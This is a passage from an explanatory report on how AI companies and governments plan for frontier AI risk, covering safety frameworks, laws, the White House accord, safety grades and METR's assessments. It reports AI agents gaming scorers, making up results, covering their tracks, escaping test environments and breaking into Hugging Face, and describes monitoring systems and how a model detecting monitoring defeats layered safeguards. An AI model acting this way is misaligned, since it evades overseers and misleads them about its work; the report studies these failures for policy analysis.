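GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised in its original 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The 2024 revision kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic couldn't even store a model unless the model was far enough from the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

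Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause.

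Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are similarly advanced and some are more careful than others. Anthropic left that case out deliberately. It argues that if one developer stops while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, which could make the world more dangerous. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

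The argument is reasonable for each company on its own, but every company can use it. If Anthropic keeps going because OpenAI might, and OpenAI keeps going because Google might, all three can follow their policies while the risk grows. The argument also assumes that a pause by one leading company would not persuade the others or their governments to act, and nobody has tested that assumption.

OpenAI's written promise is firmer. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the company says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

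Astra was the first test of this promise. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security requirements. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the model safe enough to release.

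Whether OpenAI kept its word depends on how one reads the clause. The company could say that it specified tougher controls immediately and stopped everything that fell short of them. A stricter reader would say that it had never defined the Critical standard in writing, so it set the standard after the model had probably reached it and then decided for itself that it had passed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting its framework on 18 August. By then, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

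Still, the pause did delay research. Some experiments stayed on hold into September, and OpenAI says its research suffered greatly. But the pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which Astra had no part in, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI would have paused under the framework without that public embarrassment.

OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly announce the change, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain better than the other developer's.

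Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the least about stopping development. If a model could help people cause severe harm, Google has to reduce the risk to an "acceptable level" before releasing the model outside the company, but not before using it internally or developing it further. For models that greatly speed up AI research, the rule also covers high-risk uses inside the company. Google can keep developing a model that doesn't meet this requirement as long as it considers the model secure enough against theft and tampering. It can meet that condition by matching other developers' security for similar models.

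Google recommends levels of security for dangerous models but says they will be of limited use unless the whole field adopts them. This is essentially Anthropic's argument about competition and has the same weakness.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, undermining safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, but at least for Anthropic, the texts of the pledges support the reviewers' conclusion.

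Some other changes have made the frameworks stricter. In April 2026 Google added an earlier set of warning levels and, as *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains, raised the security it expects for models that could help people do harm. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, and it has given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to demand an outside review. The public can therefore learn more about the risks than in 2023, but has less assurance that a company will stop because of them.

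Companies sometimes hold back without having promised to. When a critic listed Anthropic's retreats, Dario Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including a delay to Mythos, aggressive filtering of biological information and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost. They are good evidence about the company's intentions, but a plan has to work when the cost is higher and different people may be in charge.

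### The technical plan for more capable models

Safety frameworks specify when a company needs safeguards, but someone still has to invent safeguards that work on models more capable than today's. OpenAI combines alignment to make harmful actions less likely, monitoring to catch those that still happen, and security to limit what the model can reach. Anthropic and Google use much the same combination.

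Alignment starts with written principles. Anthropic trains its general models on what it calls a constitution, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The companies want their models to act well in situations that nobody foresaw. For example, an AI agent told to free up disk space should not delete the only copy of the user's family photos, even though no rule mentions photos.

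In *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its models to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight, even above their ethics, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Anthropic is admitting that training can fail without anyone noticing, but models have to learn this instruction through the same training. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October around five values, the most basic being faithfulness to what people intend. NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models* reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the document and that it is still exploring ways to make models absorb the principles.

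Companies also test how models behave before releasing them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a simulation in which a model had to solve extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking the surrounding computer systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. If the simulation is realistic, that is a large improvement in the behavior that led to the break-in.

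The companies acknowledge the limits of such tests. OpenAI treats a model's measured abilities as a minimum, because someone may later find a way to get more out of the model. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate them. A good result therefore becomes less reassuring as models improve, since the model may have behaved well only because it detected the test.

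Monitoring is meant to catch problems that training and testing have missed. In OpenAI's system, simple detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. The company estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

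An hour is quick for a person but may be slow for an AI agent that can act many times a minute. For released Astra-class models, OpenAI has added automatic checks that can stop a suspicious task immediately, though it expects them to interrupt some legitimate work too. OpenAI also writes that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable, and it wants future models to be so well aligned that they never trigger the monitoring.

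Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal activity. It aims to let researchers read a model's intentions directly, so that they have less need to guess them from its behavior. A complete account of how a model works would let developers check for a hidden goal before the model acted on it. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to include interpretability in its alignment checks for highly capable AI.

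In December 2026, however, Anthropic's interpretability team stopped treating a complete account of a model's mechanisms as its main goal. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such an account had proven difficult, and that the team would focus on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

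The change makes sense if very capable AI could arrive within a few years, because a method that takes ten would come too late. But it removes the part of the technical plan that might have given the strongest assurance. A tool that translates some of what happens inside a model can reveal a problem, but without a fuller understanding of the model, finding nothing is much weaker evidence that no problem exists. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also objected that "detection is not prevention," because knowing that a model has a dangerous goal doesn't tell anyone how to remove it.

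All of these methods take skilled human work, and the models are improving faster than companies can hire. The companies therefore intend to use AI to do much of the safety work. If this works, the rapid progress that makes AI dangerous will also speed up safety work. OpenAI expects that models will soon drive most of its security work, including defending against other models, and thinks this will let alignment, monitoring and security keep up with capability.

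It is hard to know whether to trust the results. Suppose an AI system writes a thousand pages of analysis concluding that its successor is safe. People would have to check the analysis, perhaps with help from other AI systems that were trained similarly and could share the same faults. Anthropic writes that AI may do much of the research behind its risk assessments at a stage when AI is also good at deception. It demands very high standards of evidence but doesn't explain how anyone would meet them. The doubts that some AI safety leaders raised at their February summit therefore remain unresolved.

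### The four tests of a plan

The frameworks cover most of the dangers that worry the companies themselves, but none of the three companies has a threshold for power centralisation, which AI risk specialists in the Delphi study put among the most likely sources of catastrophe. Anthropic comes closest by recommending controls that bind even a company's chief executive, but it doesn't promise to adopt them if other companies don't. Google considers background checks and limits on access enough to deal with misuse by insiders at its current thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. OpenAI tracks only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, which probably excludes a gradual takeover of institutions. Its separate document on legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026) covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not power centralisation.

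All three companies judge evidence of safety by standards whose meaning they decide themselves. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, Google must make it "acceptable", and Anthropic asks for a "strong argument". None of them states how small the risk has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's 2025 version isn't much of a commitment without a required level of assurance. Some of the vagueness reflects real uncertainty. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which safeguards will then be enough. But a company can't have a reliable plan for its next models until it knows what would make them safe.

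Anthropic's written policy lets outsiders check more than other companies' policies do. Its reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, see almost all of the risk report, and be free to publish their criticisms. METR, for example, objected that Anthropic's February report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Nine months later, Anthropic said something similar. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. Google aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with.

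The plans are weakest under competition, because each company makes some of its safeguards depend on what its rivals do, and commercial pressure is growing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. On that reading, Anthropic's investors are paying for the same acceleration that its safety policy treats as a danger. Anthropic doesn't claim that it can resolve this alone, and thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern all the leading developers. These bodies would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

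## What governments have planned

The European Union can legally order a company to withdraw a dangerous AI model. The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 it used export rules to make Anthropic switch off two models within a day. Both legal powers work less well on models that a company uses only internally. Those models matter because the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic was hard to see from released models alone.

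### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model carries this "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about 12 days, so the leading companies' models easily qualify.

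Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them (including by simulating attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies.

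The safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also gives a company two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a model copying itself out of the company's systems.

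On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater.

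The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act suit a danger that builds up over months. The Commission would probably evaluate the model and talk to the developer before ordering anything, and a model withdrawn from the EU could keep running elsewhere. The Act also exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. It is therefore unclear how much the Commission could do about a model that a company in California uses only to build its next model.

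### California's law and the June directive

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, partly covers internal use. It applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

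The law does not let the state block a release, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's main duties. Other state rules are stricter in places. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors.

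The federal government took its most forceful step on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had warned officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but that permission didn't cover Fable 5.

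The department relied on a 2018 law about technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Treating access to a model as an export was new, so the legal basis is uncertain.

The episode shows that the US government can remove a model from public use within a day. The same approach would be a poor way to stop a model in a loss-of-control emergency, though, because the letter restricted who could use the models. Anthropic's American staff could presumably have kept running them.

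The process also troubled people who want the government to have such a power. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports Anthropic's complaint that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow method, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic thought the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. It supports a legal power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over its limits on military use and had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", so outsiders could not easily tell whether the decision was about safety or politics.

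In early June, an executive order also set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials met the leading companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules but kept them private, which annoyed smaller developers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four things:

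- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the model from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs

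The part about breaking into other systems responds to recent events. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into outsiders' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents.

Nothing enforces the accord, which Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026). The companies also don't promise to stop training or selling models. If an auditor finds that a company's controls have failed, the board committee must make sure they are repaired, but the company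 can carry on in the meantime.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that two months later, on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by then. Outsiders can at least check whether the companies have hired an auditor. The companies will apparently hire their own auditors, as they do for their accounts, but financial auditors follow standards written by others.

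The administration has also created a Super Intelligence Force, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the force told the companies to report incidents. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due in February 2027. The Justice Department has a separate task force, which The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes as a way to coordinate prosecutions and protect American technology. Its memorandum is about misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and companies, so a model that went wrong without anyone misusing it would not fit easily within its remit.

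### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

An American AI system could cause damage in China, or the reverse, and either government might mistake an accident for an attack. When Xi Jinping visited Washington on 23–25 September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Both published the same commitments, but in different terms. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), refers to "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) refers to "AI".

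An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ* points out that neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese power network, officials would not know from the published texts whom to call, how quickly, or whether they had to identify the model. Trump said AI had taken up little of his time with Xi and that most of that discussion was about his new name for it.

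The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Bessent described it in two ways. One version covered "any military decisions" and the other the launch of a "major military operation". Under the second, an AI could pick the target of a small strike by itself.

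In China's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That is broader than Bessent's version and commits nobody to anything specific. By contrast, according to the White House's written account of a 2024 meeting between Xi and Joe Biden, both wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

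### Proposals to slow down or stop

Several rival companies backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, and far more Americans saw a slowdown as good than as bad. But it may be illegal for the companies to agree on one. Competitors who agree to hold back their products usually break antitrust law, and good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

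The Associated Press reported in September that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies hold safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Chatbot subscribers brought the lawsuit, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement through their public statements. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards could also raise antitrust concerns.

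A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid this problem, since the companies would not need to agree on the limits themselves. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include much of what the accord's signatories promised voluntarily, such as internal risk management and independent evaluation. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would go further by barring companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations.

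Some politicians want to ban superintelligence. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban and an urgent pause in advanced AI development, according to VOA. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humanity staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Wang made a much vaguer request, that AI researchers leave the "default path".

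A ban in one country would not bind the others, so people who want to stop superintelligence everywhere usually propose a treaty. Inspectors could check compliance by counting specialised chips, because training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of them. A treaty would also have large drawbacks. Everyone would lose some of AI's benefits, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. A body strong enough to police the world's computing power might also abuse that strength. Whether people think a treaty is worth these drawbacks depends mostly on how dangerous they think the race to build superintelligence would be without one.

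### The case against slowing down

The Trump administration's main objection to a slowdown is that it would help China. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said in November. Bessent argued that American companies have to stay at the frontier because their models are the best defense against attacks that use Chinese ones.

This is a serious argument against a slowdown by American companies alone. The best open Chinese models were recently only three to six months behind, so a pause much longer than that could end the American lead. Chip controls might preserve the lead for longer. The Commerce Department tightened those controls on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

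The argument against a slowdown is weaker if China joins it. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could cooperate much more on AI. When reporters asked Trump about working more closely with China, he said he would rather not, because America was so far ahead. Xi gives up little by offering to cooperate while Chinese companies are behind, and without inspections nobody would know whether China was complying with an agreement.

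A lead also doesn't protect against a system its own developers can't control. OpenAI's agents carried out the summer's best-known AI-based attack, on Hugging Face, although Bessent claimed that any such attack comes from Chinese models.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object for a different reason. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly enough for ordinary regulation to work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations adapted slowly. They also doubt that more capable systems will escape human control if companies use familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access.

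Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred plan is resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from failures wherever they come from. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to tell whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they would put the main defense against email fraud in email filters and browsers. They oppose trying to restrict advanced AI to a few companies, partly because those companies would then hold too much power and one failure could affect everybody.

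The economic record so far supports their view, since AI had caused no large change in GDP or employment by September 2026. The Hugging Face break-in fits it less well. They could call the break-in a security failure that better-defended networks would have contained, and the damage was limited. But the agents escaped from a test, so the fact that hospitals and banks are slow to adopt AI offered no protection.

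That is probably the real disagreement between the two sides. There will be time to learn from small accidents if AI has to spread through the economy before it can do great harm. But if AI can greatly speed up AI research inside one company, a far more dangerous system could exist before most employers have finished adopting the current ones. Well-defended networks and compulsory incident reports are worth having in either case, and many people who want a slowdown also support them.

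### Evidence and emergencies

Governments mostly ask companies to use methods the companies invented, so their plans depend on how well those methods work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found little evidence of how effective most risk-management measures are in practice. Tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and companies keep much of the relevant information to themselves. Most of the measures were still voluntary when the report came out in February, though a few governments had begun to make some of them law.

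The report describes "defence in depth", or combining several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions and fail independently, only 0.1% get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if the same trick defeats all three, such as a model detecting that it is being monitored, the figure stays near 10%. A law that requires three safeguards can't make them fail independently.

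Governments could also prepare for every safeguard failing. A useful emergency plan for loss of control would settle who decides that a system is out of control, who can order data centers to shut it down, how to find any copies, and whom to warn abroad. None of the laws, orders and agreements above does this. California's Office of Emergency Services will receive incident reports, but the frontier AI law gives it no procedure for stopping a model.

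In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran two narrower exercises with companies, on security incidents involving AI. In January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. The guide would help if someone attacked an AI system or used one in an attack, but it does not cover how to stop an AI system that resists being shut down.

Governments may well have unpublished plans for an AI emergency, as they do for war. But cloud companies, network operators and foreign governments would have to do much of the work, and they can't practise a plan they haven't seen.

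### How the arrangements measure up

Judged by the same tests as the company frameworks, the arrangements differ most in whether they bind anyone and whether outsiders can check them:

| Arrangement | Main risks covered | What makes it binding | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Fines, withdrawal from the EU market | The Commission |
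| California's law | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Fines of up to $1 million | The public sees frameworks; the state sees incident reports |
| June export directive | Foreign access to hacking abilities | Export law | Few people, since the evidence was not public |
| White House accord | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, misbehaving models | Nothing | Auditors the companies hire |
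| US-China channel | "Incidents", undefined | Nothing | The two governments |

The EU's and California's laws deal with part of the competition problem that weakens the companies' own plans. Every large developer that sells in Europe has the same duties there, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one by obeying the law. But a developer can still gain an advantage by using a more dangerous model internally to speed up its research, which is where the companies expect much of the competition to be.

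None of these arrangements does much about concentration of power, and some could add to it, because whoever can shut down a dangerous model can also shut down a rival's or a critic's. Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks the government needs a power to block models in extraordinary situations, but only under clear rules that apply to every company. The Commerce Department used such a power in June 2026, before those rules existed.

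## How the plans have been graded and how safeguards have performed

In July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on how well they had prepared for the gravest risks of their technology. The best grade was a D+. Grades like these mostly measure what companies have written and promised, and a well-written plan can still fail. Several safeguards failed during the summer and autumn of 2026, and companies and outside investigators published detailed accounts of how, which provide better evidence of whether such plans work.

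### The AI Safety Index

The grades come from the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek; and Mistral, Europe's top AI company.

The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results, news reports and a survey it sent to the companies. Ten indicators cover how much a company discloses, nine cover current harms, and only four cover existential safety, which is roughly whether the company could keep control of AI capable of threatening humanity. Seven reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each of six areas. They graded against a fixed standard, not against the other companies, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their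 grades on the usual American scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | F |
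| xAI | D | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F |

Some press reports say that no company scored above a D for existential safety, but The Independent reported that result in December 2025, for the previous edition.

Overall grades have slipped a little since then. Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower grade in summer and only Meta got a higher one. On existential safety, the top grade rose from D to D+, while the five companies that had an F in December got an F again. Reviewers have a lot of discretion, so a change from C+ to C may not mean much.

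The reviewers credited the leading companies for several efforts, including Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments and the filters Anthropic trains to block dangerous requests. They still judged the industry's work on existential safety "entirely inadequate". Axios reports that they didn't think these measures would stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping human control.

The reviewers also doubted that anyone inside the companies could enforce the rules. They couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely. They gave the lowest grades to xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, thought Mistral's leaders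 consistently played down the risk, and described the Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

### Doubts about the grades

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and several of its reviewers, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are well known for their warnings about it. Another, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. A panel of sceptics would presumably have given higher grades for existential safety or refused to grade it, since a company that thinks extinction far-fetched has little reason to plan for it. Mistral's F partly reflects this disagreement over how seriously to take the risk of extinction.

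The top-ranked companies' low grades are harder to blame on the panel. Anthropic says it can't commit alone to the safety measures it recommends for the whole industry, so even a reviewer who took the company at its word would have had trouble giving it a good grade.

Four companies (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) didn't answer the institute's survey, and they have the four lowest overall scores. They may have safeguards that the reviewers didn't know about. But Z.ai did answer and scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, so not answering is unlikely to fully explain the low scores. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the number of companies taking part shows that they care. Five took part this time, and *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) also reported five in December.

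Mistral objects that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and run. It argues that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models helps stop a few companies from deciding for everyone what is safe. The first argument works for a bank that wants a safe chatbot, but not for someone who downloads the model to misuse it. The second is a good point, and the index gives little attention to concentration of power.

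The most serious problem is that the index grades policies and procedures much more than results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* makes a similar point, that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use. For example, the reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, on evidence up to 3 June, because it runs a broad set of tests and works with many outside testers. But by late May, AI agents in OpenAI's training runs had already found an unauthorised way onto the internet. The reviewers couldn't have known this, and it seems OpenAI didn't either.

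The transparency index that Lynch described measures only how much companies reveal about their models. Its average score has also fallen, and low transparency makes every other rating less reliable.

### Assessors with inside access

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, covers fewer companies than the index and gives no grades, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and other private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

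METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that some agents escaped from test environments and others made up results or tried to cover their tracks. METR published these findings in May, two months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

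The two assessments are compatible. The index's reviewers doubted that companies could control much more capable future systems. METR found that present systems already misbehave, but thought they could do so only on a small scale.

METR also checked Anthropic's own February 2026 risk report and thought its evidence was inadequate, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, because better evidence emerged after the model's release.

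The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic raised its ratings for two of four main risks in the 186-page report, though neither went above "low". The rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also raised its rating for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons because it had discovered an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests.

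In its public report, Anthropic put the research speed-up below a factor of two, but according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it conceded in the private version that the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. The public statement wasn't false, since Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But it left out a doubt that mattered, because a doubling was part of Anthropic's definition of its threshold for dangerous acceleration. METR thought that calling the figure roughly two would have been more informative.

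METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, even though they might already have crossed the threshold of a twofold acceleration. Nobody can measure the acceleration precisely enough for a safety policy that depends on whether it is above or below two. METR's later estimate, based on benchmark scores, ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumed distribution of difficulty across the test tasks.

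METR's review supports the part of the plan that relies on outside checks, because METR noticed what the public report had left out. But METR published its correction about 12 weeks after the report appeared and almost four months after the date the report describes. If AI progress keeps accelerating, AI will advance further and further during a delay of that length.

Companies also decide what reviewers see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on the text of Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but allowed its publication without redactions. Still, if companies can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favorable than those they block. Anthropic has announced that it will give independent evaluators more access, and Jurkovic and colleagues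 expect future reviews to have different terms.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of safeguards began in a safety test. ExploitGym measures whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards, to see what its models could do at their best, and meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told TechCentral.ie, in *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, that roughly 200 of the tasks were impossible. Many agents concluded the same about their own tasks and looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, describes what happened:

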